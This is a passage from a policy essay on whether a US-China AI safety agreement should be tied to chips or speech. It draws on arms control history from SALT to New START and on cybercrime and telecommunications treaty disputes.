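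In the farm talks, American threats achieved less than packages that tied issues together. Davis found that the strongest threats raised the chance of major liberalisation in Japan by 38 percentage points but had no significant effect on the EU. Even in Japan, the result depended on how secure the ruling party was. With a specific threat in place, the predicted chance was 15 percent when the party held 40 percent of the lower house and 74 percent when it held 60 percent. Governments that felt weak were afraid to be seen giving in to foreigners. Unlike China, Japan was also an ally that relied on American protection.

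The other side is more likely to see a demand as pressure when it has little to do with the subject under negotiation. In *Why Collaborate?*, Haas (1980) distinguishes tactical linkage, in which a government adds an unrelated subject for leverage, from substantive linkage, in which the parties have come to believe, based on shared knowledge, that they cannot manage one subject without the other. Chips and AI safety are substantively linked because developers need advanced chips to train the most capable models. Censorship and engineered pathogens have no connection that both Washington and Beijing accept, so Chinese officials would treat a demand about censorship as tactical.

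Haas thought the law of the sea talks had combined issues too early, because ocean resources had little in common beyond being in the ocean. *Issue linkage in the Law of the Sea* (2011), a blog post, flatly rejects this view. Negotiators finished the package in 1982, but the United States refused to sign because of the seabed mining provisions, though it accepted most of the rest.

A tactical connection between issues can become a substantive one, for instance if a safety rule requires companies to keep records of their users. In *A Strategic Theory of Regime Integration and Separation*, Johnson and Urpelainen (2012) use environmental agreements to argue that states combine two subjects when cooperation on one *harms* their aims on the other, and keep them separate when it helps. By that reasoning, speech and surveillance will stay out of an AI agreement only as long as its safety measures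 don't harm either side's aims on those subjects.

### Chips for safety

The second package has the same basic structure as a chips-for-safety deal, in which the United States would relax its export controls and China would accept safety duties that burden it more than they burden the United States.

Some safety duties don't need such a trade. A promise to report an escaped model is like the balanced deal in the example, while a cap on computing power is like the unequal one. An agreement limited to duties like reporting could leave chips out.

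Where compensation is necessary, chips would be especially useful because they would give Chinese developers, who are short of computing power, a reason to argue at home for safety rules, as Japanese exporters once argued for rice imports. American chipmakers would also want the sales.

A can't take back chips it has delivered, so B could take its 4 and then stop observing the safety deal. To reduce this risk, A could sell the chips in batches, each conditional on compliance so far, or let Chinese companies rent chips in data centres abroad, since it can cut off that access later. Washington could offer to ease the November restrictions on such rentals, which would be a fairly reversible concession.

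Chip access also affects the danger that the safety deal is supposed to reduce. More chips would let China build more capable models and perhaps better surveillance systems, which were among Washington's original reasons for the controls. The example's loss of 2 for A may therefore be too low. A would still accept the package at any loss below 5, but a member of Congress who cared a great deal about Xinjiang might put the loss above that.

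Merely offering to link issues can look like a sign of weakness, according to earlier work by the political scientist James Morrow that Poast cites. If Chinese officials took an offer of chips as proof that Washington was desperate for a safety deal, they might demand more in return.

### How a tied issue can shorten an agreement's life

Linkage also affects how long an agreement lasts. Suppose, again for illustration, that a safety deal has a 95 percent chance of surviving each year. Its chance of lasting five years is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent. If it is tied to a second deal with an independent 80 percent chance of surviving each year, and both end if either fails, the chance that they survive each year is 0.95 × 0.80, or 76 percent, and the chance that they last five years is about 25 percent.

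Assuming that the two agreements fail independently may make tying them look somewhat worse than it is, because a single crisis over Taiwan could end both at once. But even if the safety deal failed only in years when the tied issue failed anyway, the pair would have about a 33 percent chance of surviving five years.

Adding an issue that both sides want can still make a deal worse. Suppose the balanced safety deal gives each side a benefit of 4 for every year it survives, and the tied issue adds another 2. Over five years, the safety deal alone is worth about 17 to each state on average, but the package is worth only about 14 because it tends to collapse sooner. The two governments would do better to sign separate agreements, so that each can last as long as possible.

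The usual argument for tying issues together is that it gives both sides more to lose by cheating. McGinnis (1986), in *Issue Linkage and the Evolution of International Cooperation*, proved that states in several continuing relationships can sustain cooperation on an issue even where it would not be rational if that issue stood alone. Suppose a state that cheats on safety gains 10 but loses 8 from reduced cooperation, while a state that cheats on trade gains 5 and loses 15. If the agreements are separate, the safety deal fails and the trade deal holds. If cheating on either ends both, a state that cheats on both gains 15 and loses 23, so it keeps both agreements. *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* describes this as reallocating slack enforcement power, and finds that the advantage reverses when the issues are complements, meaning that success on one makes success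 on the other more valuable.

Some historical evidence supports the reply. Poast found that weak states between two rivals suffered fewer invasions when their alliances included trade provisions, and that their allies broke the terms less often. Trade may have given those allies a reason to stay, or states may have offered trade only where they already meant to keep the alliance.

Linkage helps and harms cooperation through the same mechanism. *Linkage Politics* (Lohmann 1997) shows that tying punishments together can strengthen cooperation, but that a breach in one relationship can then bring down the other. It also shows that governments are sometimes better off keeping domestic and international issues apart. In the example, deterrence would have to improve a great deal to make up for the added risk. Even if the tie made the safety deal unbreakable, the other issue's annual survival chance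 would have to rise from 0.80 to 0.95 for the pair to match the safety deal's original chance of survival.

So the case for linkage is strongest when the safety deal could not pass alone. B would refuse the unequal deal without linkage, and a 25 percent chance of a deal lasting five years is better than no agreement. Linking the balanced deal to other issues puts at risk an agreement both sides would have signed anyway.

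### Why speech is hard to trade

Speech has few of the qualities that make chips useful in a bargain. Chinese officials treat control of political information as part of what keeps the Communist Party in power, so they could lose far more from a broad concession than the 6 in the example. No organised group in China can openly lobby for one either, and the censorship is meant to silence the dissidents who would benefit.

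For the United States, the problem is constitutional. If Beijing asked Washington to stop American chatbots from calling Taiwan a country, the First Amendment would prevent the government from complying, whatever it received in return. The United States has refused such obligations before. When it ratified the main UN treaty on civil and political rights in 1992, it entered a reservation to the article requiring states to ban war propaganda and incitement to hatred.

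Yet states sometimes make concessions on values in exchange for other benefits. In August 2002 Turkey's parliament legalised broadcasting in Kurdish and abolished the peacetime death penalty because it wanted the EU to open membership talks. Poast also cites work by Emilie Hafner-Burton, who found that trade agreements which explicitly tie preferences to human rights standards compel governments to respect those standards. In 1975 the Soviet Union rejected a trade agreement because of the Jackson-Vanik amendment's emigration terms, but then signed the Helsinki accords, which included human rights provisions.

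The closest test involved China itself. In May 1993 President Bill Clinton made the next renewal of China's normal trade terms depend on progress on human rights. The conditions covered emigration, prison labour, political prisoners and permission for foreign radio and television broadcasts. China released some prisoners but did not change its system of political control. A year later Clinton acknowledged that China had not made the overall progress he had required, but he renewed the trade terms anyway and ended the link. American exporters had lobbied hard for him to drop the human rights conditions, whereas exporters in the farm talks had pressed their own governments to accept the difficult concession.

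These cases suggest that states will trade small concessions on speech, such as a prisoner's release or a broadcasting licence, but that larger changes require a prize as big as EU membership and some support at home. China needed the American market more in 1994 than it does now, and it still refused to make larger changes. A safety agreement would be a much smaller prize than EU membership or access to the American market.

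Diplomats may have reason to discuss speech even when nobody intends to trade concessions on it. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, observes that governments negotiating over several issues often admit that they care less about one than another. Such an admission can make their firmness on the other issue more believable. If Chinese officials made concessions on incident reports but none on censorship, the Americans would have more reason to believe that the refusal was not a bluff.

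## Did nuclear arms control stay apart from quarrels over human rights and war?

Washington and Moscow negotiated over nuclear weapons for more than half a century while they quarrelled over Vietnam, dissidents, Afghanistan and Ukraine. Disputes over human rights damaged their trade and embarrassed their leaders, but did not end any arms agreement. Invasions did more harm to arms control. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 stopped arms talks before they began, the invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 stopped a treaty from being ratified, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led to the end of data exchanges and inspections. After the last two invasions, both governments still largely kept to the agreed weapons limits for years.

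### Linkage and SALT I

President Lyndon Johnson had tried to keep arms talks apart from other conflicts. In July 1968 he announced that the United States and the Soviet Union would discuss limits on strategic weapons, the long-range missiles and bombers each could use to strike the other's territory. On August 20 the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, asked to see Johnson, who received him quickly because he expected to set a summit date, according to *Soviet Union, January 1969–October 1970*, a State Department volume of declassified papers. Dobrynin had instead come to tell him about the invasion of Czechoslovakia. The planned talks never took place, according to University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*.

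Richard Nixon, who succeeded Johnson in January 1969, rejected the attempt to keep arms control separate from other disputes. In a letter to his secretary of state on February 4, he wrote that confrontation in one place and real cooperation in another "cannot long be sustained simultaneously". He thought that insulating an agreement from other conflicts might suit cultural exchanges, but that Moscow could use arms talks as a "safety valve" while it refused to compromise elsewhere. He wanted the timing of missile talks to depend partly on progress in the Middle East and in the Paris negotiations on Vietnam. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, later argued similarly in Time's *The Detente Dilemma* that after every aggressive Soviet move, people would say the new tension made arms talks even more important.

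Nixon denied that the linkage was artificial. His staff argued in talking points that political conflicts, not the arms race, had caused almost all past crises, so a missile deal alone would not make anyone safe. In Haas's terms, Nixon was claiming a substantive link, but the Soviets saw a tactical one. The Soviet chargé in Washington warned a Nixon aide that Moscow was highly sensitive to any hint that one subject was being used as "blackmail" on another, though he thought it would accept talks on all subjects at once. Llewellyn Thompson, a former American ambassador to Moscow, told Nixon that demanding concessions before the missile talks might backfire.

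The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki that November, with no settlement in Vietnam or the Middle East. By the following spring, it was Nixon who wanted a summit. The invasion of Cambodia had hurt his popularity, and he hoped a summit would quiet the antiwar movement. The State Department's *Study on US Soviet Summits, 1972-79* (1985), a declassified history, says Dobrynin stalled and raised the Middle East, Southeast Asia and a European security conference. Kissinger considered these the Soviet "prices" for a summit, and later wrote that the Soviets "were playing our game of 1969".

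Linkage worked better between closely related subjects. In May 1971 Washington and Moscow agreed to conclude limits on defensive and offensive missiles together, although Moscow had wanted to settle the defensive limits first. Kissinger had also linked talks on Western access to Berlin with progress on SALT, and a Berlin agreement followed that September.

The Vietnam War tested the arrangement much more severely in 1972. The Nixon Foundation's *Keeping Moscow Off Balance* (2018) recounts that after North Vietnam launched an offensive on March 30, American bombers struck the North and accidentally hit four Soviet merchant ships. Nixon told Kissinger in a memo that the coming Moscow summit could not be the main consideration and that he meant to cancel it himself unless the situation improved. On May 8 he announced the mining of North Vietnam's harbours. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev still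 received him in Moscow two weeks later. On May 26 they signed the SALT I agreements, a treaty limiting missile defences and a five-year freeze on launchers for offensive missiles.

Both leaders had strong reasons to go ahead. The State Department history says that the Soviets greatly valued an accompanying statement of principles, which they saw as American recognition of their full equality as a superpower. Nixon faced an election in November, and the historian David Tal concludes that the administration had put linkage aside by 1971 because it needed the agreement and the summit for his re-election (reviewed in Gala 2014, *H-Diplo Article Review*). Gala goes further and doubts that Nixon's policy ever really differed from his predecessors', since arms control had always been political.

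Linkage also brought Nixon little on Vietnam. According to the History News Network account of the newer evidence, Moscow and Beijing did press Hanoi to negotiate, but their pressure was not decisive. SALT I survived a war in which the United States was bombing a Soviet ally, even though Nixon had said that arms control could not stay separate from such conflicts for long.

### Emigration, trade and the Jackson-Vanik amendment

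Three months after the Moscow summit, the Soviet government began charging emigrants large fees for the education they had received. According to the Carnegie Council, the main target was Soviet Jews leaving for Israel and the West. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik responded with an amendment to an American trade bill, so the demand for linkage now came from Congress rather than the president. The amendment denied normal tariff treatment to communist countries that restricted emigration, though the president could grant yearly waivers.

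Kissinger tried to satisfy both sides. In a letter to Jackson on October 18, 1974, quoted by the Jewish Virtual Library, he reported Soviet assurances that emigration would rise promptly from its 1973 level. Jackson publicly named 60,000 people a year as the standard. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, privately told Kissinger that Moscow had given no such assurance. President Gerald Ford signed the bill in January 1975, and within days Moscow rejected the trade agreement that depended on it. A separate law had also capped American government credits at $300 million, though Soviet leaders had hoped for as much as $40 billion, according to *Jackson-Vanik Agreement*, an encyclopedia entry.

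People still disagree about whether the amendment helped. The table's figures for 1971 to 1975 come from an American government file in the Reagan Library. The file includes a warning that such statistics vary widely. The figures for 1977 to 1980 come from JTA's *Behind the Headlines Ups and Downs of Jewish Emigration*, and the last figure comes from the encyclopedia entry.

| Year | Jewish emigrants from the Soviet Union | Circumstances |
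|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 14,300 | Before the education fee |
| 1973 | 34,800 | Trade terms under debate in Congress |
| 1974 | 20,200 | Passage of the amendment increasingly likely |
| 1975 | 13,209 | Amendment in force, trade agreement rejected |
| 1977 | 16,736 | Amendment in force |
| 1979 | 51,320 | SALT II signed |
| 1980 | Under 22,000 | After the invasion of Afghanistan |
| 1990 | 213,042 | Moscow seeking American trade and aid |

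Critics point to the fall in Soviet emigration after 1973. A Los Angeles Times (1988) opinion article put average emigration from 1975 to 1986 at 12,814 people a year, about a fifth of Jackson's standard. Supporters respond that the Soviet government let far more people leave in 1979 and 1990, when it wanted better relations.

The amendment was in force throughout 1975–1990, so it cannot by itself explain why almost four times as many people left in 1979 as in 1975, or why the number then fell by more than half in a year. The general state of US-Soviet relations fits the figures better. The law may still have encouraged Moscow to let more people leave when it thought a waiver was possible, but no president granted the Soviet Union one until December 1990.

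Emigration figures also provide little information about the people who stayed. The Wende Museum's *The Education Tax and the Jackson-Vanik Amendment* records that the number of refuseniks, people the authorities would not let leave, grew even as the number of exit visas increased. The authorities meant their treatment of refuseniks to intimidate other dissidents.

The quarrel did much less damage to arms control than to trade. Five weeks after Kissinger's letter to Jackson, Ford and Brezhnev agreed in Vladivostok on equal overall limits on strategic weapons, and Brezhnev dropped a demand to count American weapons based in Western Europe. SALT II negotiations continued after the trade agreement collapsed, but they slowed because the two sides could not agree whether the limits should cover a Soviet bomber and American cruise missiles.

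### Human rights and security in one document

On August 1, 1975, 35 states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Helsinki Final Act, which covered military security, borders, trade and human rights in a single text. The Soviet Union wanted the Act to recognize Europe's postwar frontiers. In return, it accepted a principle on freedom of thought, conscience and religion, along with promises to make foreign newspapers easier to obtain and to improve journalists' working conditions. Advocates of a narrow AI agreement want to avoid linking security to speech in this way.

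The signatories could accept this combination partly because the Final Act was not a legally binding treaty. It also contained a principle against intervention in internal affairs, which Soviet officials cited when Western governments complained about repression. A similar text on AI might be just as easy to sign, but states could still argue over whether criticizing repression counts as intervention.

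Soviet dissidents took the promises literally, and in May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and others founded a group in Moscow to report violations. The authorities arrested Orlov nine months later, and a court sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp and five in internal exile. By 1982 so few members remained free that the group disbanded. Dissidents could cite the Final Act, which their own government had signed and published, and foreign diplomats could raise their cases at later review conferences, but the Act did not keep them out of prison.

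Arms talks continued during the dispute over their trials, which was largely about speech. In July 1978, while a Moscow court was trying Anatoly Shcharansky, another member of Orlov's group, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance flew to Geneva for SALT II talks with Gromyko. President Jimmy Carter protested by cancelling official visits and blocking the sale of an American computer to the Soviet news agency. He had made human rights a central part of his foreign policy, but he would not delay an arms agreement over them.

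The Helsinki Final Act did eventually help arms control. It required notice of large military exercises, and in 1983 a follow-up conference in Madrid agreed on a package that combined new human rights provisions with further talks on military confidence-building. Those talks ended in Stockholm in September 1986, when the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspections of military activities, which it had long resisted. Mikhail Gorbachev, who had become Soviet leader the year before, may deserve more of the credit than the package. Still, putting human rights promises in the same document did not prevent a military agreement, and may have given Western governments a reason to keep working on both subjects.

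### SALT II after Afghanistan

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on June 18, 1979. It limited each side to 2,400 strategic missile launchers and bombers, and to 2,250 by the end of 1981. The treaty needed the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and 19 senators listed serious concerns in a letter, according to a State Department summary of the ratification papers. A dispute over a Soviet brigade in Cuba then occupied the White House for much of the autumn.

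Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in late December. On January 3, 1980, Carter asked the Senate to put off debate on the treaty. The White House (1980) said that he still considered ratification in the national interest, but that the invasion had made it "inappropriate at this time".

The invasion of Afghanistan ended any chance of a vote on the treaty that winter, but the treaty might have failed anyway. Edward Rowny told the interviewer in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Edward L. Rowny* that it had about 55 votes and had been "dead in the water" for months. Rowny was not a neutral witness, since he had represented the American military chiefs at the talks and left to oppose the result. A January 1980 press report in the CIA's reading room shows that people in Washington disagreed about whether the treaty had been close to failure before the invasion.

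SALT II's limits outlasted the effort to ratify it. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* notes that international law still barred each signatory from defeating the treaty's purpose. Ronald Reagan had attacked the treaty in his 1980 campaign, but in 1982 he promised not to undercut it if the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. In 1985 he retired an older missile submarine so that a new one would not push the United States over a limit on missiles with multiple warheads.

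Soviet compliance was more doubtful. The Reagan administration accused Moscow of deploying a prohibited new missile and of encrypting test data that the treaty required it to leave readable. The Soviet Union had declared 2,504 launchers and bombers when it signed. The treaty would have required it to remove about 250 of them, but its total stayed close to 2,504. Both sides therefore observed the ceilings that required little change, but the largest reduction depended on ratification, and the treaty was never ratified. In November 1986, nearly a year after the treaty would have expired, the United States deliberately exceeded one of the limits.

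### New START and the invasion of Ukraine

Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in April 2010, less than two years after Russia's war with Georgia. The treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and provided for data exchanges and up to 18 on-site inspections a year.

The New START treaty survived a decade of quarrels between the United States and Russia. In 2012 Congress lifted the Jackson-Vanik trade restrictions on Russia, but the same law imposed sanctions on Russians involved in human rights abuses. Russia retaliated by banning Americans from adopting Russian children. It annexed Crimea in 2014 and interfered in the 2016 American election. Even so, both countries met the treaty's limits by the deadline in February 2018. On February 3, 2021, they completed a five-year extension, one day after a Moscow court sent the opposition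 leader Alexei Navalny to prison.

The full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 ended much of this cooperation, and the United States acted first. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Washington broke off a separate dialogue with Moscow on strategic stability. The two sides had already paused inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to resume them, saying that Western sanctions and travel restrictions would keep its own inspectors from working.

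On February 21, 2023, Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the New START treaty. He argued that Washington could not seek Russia's defeat in Ukraine and also expect access to Russian nuclear bases. Russia said it would still respect the treaty's numerical limits, but it stopped exchanging data, and the United States later withheld its own. That June, President Biden's national security adviser offered arms talks without waiting for the two countries to resolve their other differences. Moscow turned the offer down. In January 2024, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said Russia saw no basis for such talks while the West was waging what he called a hybrid war against it, and he rejected the American attempt to "compartmentalise" the subject.

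Washington was therefore asking Moscow to keep arms control separate from other disputes, which Washington itself had stopped doing a year earlier. Its reasons for ending the dialogue were understandable, but ending it made the later offer easier for Russia to dismiss as self-interested. American officials also wanted the inspections more than Russian officials seemed to, so withholding them gave Moscow leverage, much as cancelling military channels had given Beijing leverage in 2022.

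### After the treaty expired

New START expired on February 5, 2026. Putin had offered to keep its central limits for another year if the United States did too. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in August that Washington had not accepted the offer because it wanted a better agreement that included China. Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy in Geneva, blamed American nuclear ambitions in a Russian state media report, Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026). Russia had itself ended the cooperation needed to verify the limits. But the American wish to include China also made a simple extension harder, because China had long refused to negotiate reductions with two countries whose arsenals were much larger than its own.

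By September no treaty limited the US or Russian nuclear arsenal. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026) reports the Kremlin's complaint that talks on a replacement treaty were overdue. At least in those remarks, the Kremlin's spokesman no longer demanded a settlement in Ukraine first.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 and held a meeting with Putin there the same day. The three promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no date for it and announced no negotiations on reducing arsenals. Their declaration did not mention the wars in Ukraine or Iran.

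Reagan and Gorbachev argued about human rights and the war in Afghanistan, where Soviet troops were still fighting, but at their 1987 summit they signed a detailed treaty to eliminate all their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) contrasts that summit's joint statement, which named Afghanistan, with the three leaders' text from Shenzhen, which left out both wars. The three leaders agreed on very little and set no limits on weapons.

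### Why some agreements survived

| Agreement or talks | Main quarrel | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Planned missile talks, 1968 | Invasion of Czechoslovakia | Did not open under Johnson |
| SALT I, 1972 | Vietnam war | Signed and approved |
| SALT II talks, 1975–79 | Emigration and trials of dissidents | Continued until signature |
| SALT II ratification, 1980 | Invasion of Afghanistan | Stopped, though both sides largely kept the ceilings |
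| Intermediate-range missile treaty, 1987 | Afghanistan and human rights | Signed and ratified |
| New START, 2011–21 | Human rights sanctions, Crimea, election interference | Limits met and treaty extended |
| New START, 2022–26 | Invasion of Ukraine | Inspections and data exchanges ended, though both sides promised to keep the limits until expiry |

Mutual vulnerability explains why the talks began. According to a Defense Department history, Nixon's government joined SALT because the two countries had reached parity, meaning either could absorb a devastating first strike and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. Extra missiles added little safety, which also helps explain why neither side rushed past the ceilings when cooperation broke down. But each country could still destroy the other in 1980 and 2023, so vulnerability cannot explain why agreements failed in those years while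 others survived.

The way each agreement was verified explains more about whether political quarrels could disrupt it. Each side monitored the SALT agreements mainly with its own satellites, radars and listening posts, which needed no permission from the other. New START's inspectors needed visas, flights and a host government willing to admit them, so a political quarrel could quickly stop their work. Satellites can count missile silos but not the warheads on each missile. In early 2024 the State Department could not certify that Russia had stayed under the warhead limit, although it had seen no large-scale activity above that limit.

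Satellites were not enough to get SALT II through the Senate, however. The Iranian revolution had closed American listening posts that monitored Soviet missile tests, and opponents used the loss to argue that the United States could no longer verify the treaty. Because treaties need a two-thirds vote, a minority of senators could also demand concessions on other subjects. In 2010, Obama won over some senators by promising to spend more than $80 billion on America's nuclear weapons complex. Domestic ratification cannot explain Russia's suspension, though, because Putin faced no independent legislature.

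Whether arms control stayed apart from other quarrels may have depended mainly on how much each leader wanted the agreement at the time. Nixon and Brezhnev wanted SALT I enough to overlook Vietnam, and Gorbachev wanted to reduce military spending. Putin seems to have valued putting pressure on Washington more than receiving American data on missiles. This explanation can become circular, because it is easy to decide afterwards that a leader who walked away never cared. For 1972, at least, declassified papers record what both sides wanted before they signed.

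The United States and the Soviet Union kept negotiating over nuclear arms while they argued openly about censored newspapers, imprisoned dissidents and closed borders. That is encouraging for an AI agreement that leaves speech out. An invasion of Taiwan would threaten US-China cooperation far more than another dispute over what a chatbot may say.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

American and Soviet negotiators could discuss missile launchers without involving Soviet censorship, but a rule on how chatbots handle dangerous requests might affect how they handle political ones. A chatbot may refuse one question about a virus and another about Tiananmen, and the same company, filters and training staff may be responsible for both refusals.

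Each superpower feared nuclear weapons that the other government controlled, so it gained little from limiting its own unless the other did too. With AI, a government also has to fear accidents in its own companies' laboratories and misuse by its own residents. It would benefit from some precautions even if its rival ignored them, which could make an agreement on those precautions more durable than a missile treaty.

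But governments owned the missiles. Reagan could keep to a SALT limit by ordering the navy to retire a submarine. An American president who promised that AI developers would test their models or report when a model escapes would need legal authority over private companies, which could lobby against the rule or challenge it in court. China's government has more direct power over its developers, but those developers also have commercial reasons to release models quickly and sell them abroad. Each company that must comply could break the agreement, perhaps without its government knowing.

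Copying makes AI models harder to limit than missile launchers. SALT I could freeze launchers because a silo takes months to build and stays where it is, whereas a model's trained parameters are a file that someone can duplicate in hours and hide on ordinary storage. A government that deletes one copy cannot prove that no others exist. A treaty partner that exceeds a limit on launchers or large data centres can later return to it, but publishing a dangerous model's parameters would be an irreversible breach because nobody could recall them.

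## What did disputes over speech do to earlier agreements on computer networks?

Unlike missiles, computer networks carry political messages, so governments that negotiate over hacking or spam soon have to consider what people may say online. This has happened in four major negotiations since the late 1990s. European governments moved racist content out of a cybercrime treaty, which the United States then joined. A telecommunications conference in Dubai split in 2012, partly over an article on spam. UN talks on state hacking produced norms without settling what counts as harmful information, then broke down for a different reason. The newest treaty, which opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, omits the speech offences that Russia wanted, but Russia is trying to add them through a protocol.

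### The Budapest Convention and its optional protocol

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Convention on Cybercrime for signature in Budapest in November 2001. Parties promise to outlaw certain acts and to help one another collect electronic evidence. *The Council of Europe Convention on Cybercrime*, by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, lists five offences concerning attacks on computers and data, such as breaking in or intercepting messages, and four others: forgery, fraud, child sexual abuse images and copyright infringement.

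The drafters also considered outlawing racist propaganda. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2003), many delegations supported this, but others had strong concerns about freedom of expression, and the committee could not reach consensus. The Council of Europe therefore wrote a separate protocol, which opened for signature in January 2003. Countries that join it must outlaw the public distribution of racist material online, racist threats and insults, and the denial of genocide.

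A court case had already shown why this would be difficult for the United States. In 2001 an American judge ruled on a French order that Yahoo block French users' access to Nazi material. *Hate-Speech Protocol to Cybercrime Convention* (2002), a note in an American law journal, reports that the judge found the order was a "real and immediate" threat to the company's First Amendment rights. An appeals court later dismissed the case without settling the free-speech question.

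The protocol makes some allowance for countries with strong free-speech laws. A party can decline to outlaw material that promotes discrimination without hatred or violence, and it can opt out of the offences of insult and genocide denial. But it must outlaw public material that promotes hatred. American courts protect most such material, and even calls for violence unless the speaker means to provoke immediate lawbreaking and is likely to succeed. The protocol would therefore have conflicted with American law even if the United States had used every available reservation.

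The United States helped draft the protocol but told the Council of Europe that it would not join, because the final text conflicted with the Constitution. The US Department of Justice's *Council of Europe Convention on Cybercrime*, a set of questions and answers, stresses that the two treaties are separate, so a country that joins only the main convention need not help investigate crimes created by the protocol. The Senate approved the convention on August 3, 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service.

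The Council of Europe's *The Convention on Cybercrime* now lists 84 parties to the main convention, including Seychelles and Kazakhstan, whose membership takes effect in early 2027. The protocol on racist speech had 38 parties in June 2026, and nine more countries had signed without ratifying, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). The United States, Britain, Japan and Australia had neither signed nor ratified it. But the United States has signed a second protocol, on electronic evidence, so the dispute over racist speech did not stop it from seeking closer cooperation on other crimes.

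This arrangement disadvantaged European investigators because American companies hosted much of the racist material that European governments wanted removed. The protocol was therefore weakest where those governments most needed help. The governments accepted this because American help against hacking and fraud mattered more to them.

The Budapest Convention can still apply to speech offences left off its list, because its powers to collect evidence cover any crime that leaves electronic traces, and parties are expected to help one another with such evidence. ARTICLE 19 objects that the treaty does not consistently require dual criminality, the rule that a country has to help only if the act is a crime in both countries. The Justice Department answers that the United States can refuse a request that would violate the First Amendment. Any party can also refuse requests that concern political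 offences or threaten its essential interests, but this protects speakers only if the government receiving the request wants to protect them.

### Dubai and the article on spam

In December 2012 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, held a conference in Dubai to update a 1988 treaty on international telephone and data traffic. Western governments feared that Russia, China and several Arab states would use the update to bring the internet under government control. Midway through the conference, a group that included Russia circulated a draft giving states more power over the internet within their borders, then withdrew it.

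Negotiators tried to ease fears of censorship with a sentence in the first article: "These Regulations do not address the content-related aspects of telecommunications." But another article asked governments to try to prevent "unsolicited bulk electronic communications", meaning spam. African governments had reason to want this article because spam used up scarce and expensive international bandwidth. Terry Kramer, who led the American delegation, objected that spam was a form of content and that regulating it would lead to regulating political and cultural speech.

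Kramer's concern had some basis. In 1999 a Shanghai court sentenced Lin Hai, a software engineer, to two years in prison for giving 30,000 email addresses to a dissident newsletter in the United States. The newsletter's editors sent it to people in China who had not asked for it, partly so that recipients could truthfully say they had never subscribed. A government could block the newsletter and call this spam control under the Dubai text. The sentence in the first article would not clearly prevent this, because a government can block a mailing for its volume without mentioning its content.

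On the other hand, China already blocked such newsletters without needing a treaty, and under the spam article governments were only asked to "endeavour" to act. The article would mainly have given censors a respectable justification, which is a real harm but a smaller one than giving them a new power.

Spam was one of several American objections. Kramer also opposed an article on network security, wording that might have extended the rules to internet companies, and a resolution on the ITU's role in the internet. The last dispute was about whether to recognise a right of states to access international telecommunication services, not about content. Countries under American sanctions wanted this right, and when Iran called a vote, the conference approved it by 77 to 33, with 8 abstentions. The United States then said it would not sign, and Britain and Canada also refused.

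Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign, 89 signed at the end of the conference, including Russia, China, Brazil and South Korea. The 55 that did not sign included the United States, Japan, India and every member of the EU, although some of the 55 said only that they needed to consult their governments first. The new rules took effect in 2015 for the countries that had accepted them, but the 1988 rules still apply to their dealings with countries that have not.

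The split did little practical damage. Telecommunications companies set most of their terms in private contracts, so calls kept going through. Countries therefore lost almost nothing by refusing the new text, which helps explain why disputes over spam and a line in the preamble were enough to divide the conference. Governments that badly wanted an agreement might have worked harder on the wording.

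### "Cybersecurity" and "information security"

In 1998, Russia first asked the UN General Assembly to consider how states behave online. American and European diplomats usually call the subject cybersecurity, by which they mean protecting computers, networks and data from attack. Russian and Chinese diplomats prefer "information security", which also covers protecting a society from information that its government considers harmful.

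A 2009 agreement among members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, including Russia and China, shows how much the second term covers. One threat it lists is the spread of information harmful to other states' political systems and "spiritual, moral and cultural environment". In 2011 Russia, China and two Central Asian governments proposed a UN code of conduct under which states would help curb information that incites "terrorism, secessionism or extremism" or undermines other countries' stability. A computer virus and a news report could both be security threats under that code.

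The General Assembly gave the subject to a series of expert groups from a few countries. The first failed to agree on a report in 2005, and one of its disputes was whether to discuss content or only infrastructure. Later groups made progress by concentrating on what states do to computers. In July 2015, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms. For instance, governments should not damage another country's critical infrastructure or attack its computer emergency response teams. The norms did not cover the theft of trade secrets, which Obama and Xi addressed in a separate agreement that September.

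The 2015 report included a norm that governments should respect UN resolutions on human rights online, including freedom of expression, and a passage affirming each state's sovereignty over the network infrastructure on its territory. American officials could quote the norm to criticise censorship, and Chinese officials could quote the passage on sovereignty to defend it, without either government having to change its policy.

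Diplomats later gave the subject a similarly ambiguous name. A statement by the Russian Federation (2024) refers to a UN working group on "Security of and in the Use of" information and communications technologies. Security *of* the technology is close to the Western idea of cybersecurity, but security *in its use* could extend to what people publish with it. Each side could therefore accept the name while keeping its own definition.

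The next group of experts failed to agree in June 2017 because of a dispute about how international law applies to cyberattacks, not about speech. They disagreed especially about the right of self-defence, countermeasures against an attacker and the laws of war. Cuba's expert argued that accepting the proposed language would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations. The American expert complained that some governments seemed to want no limits on what they could do there.

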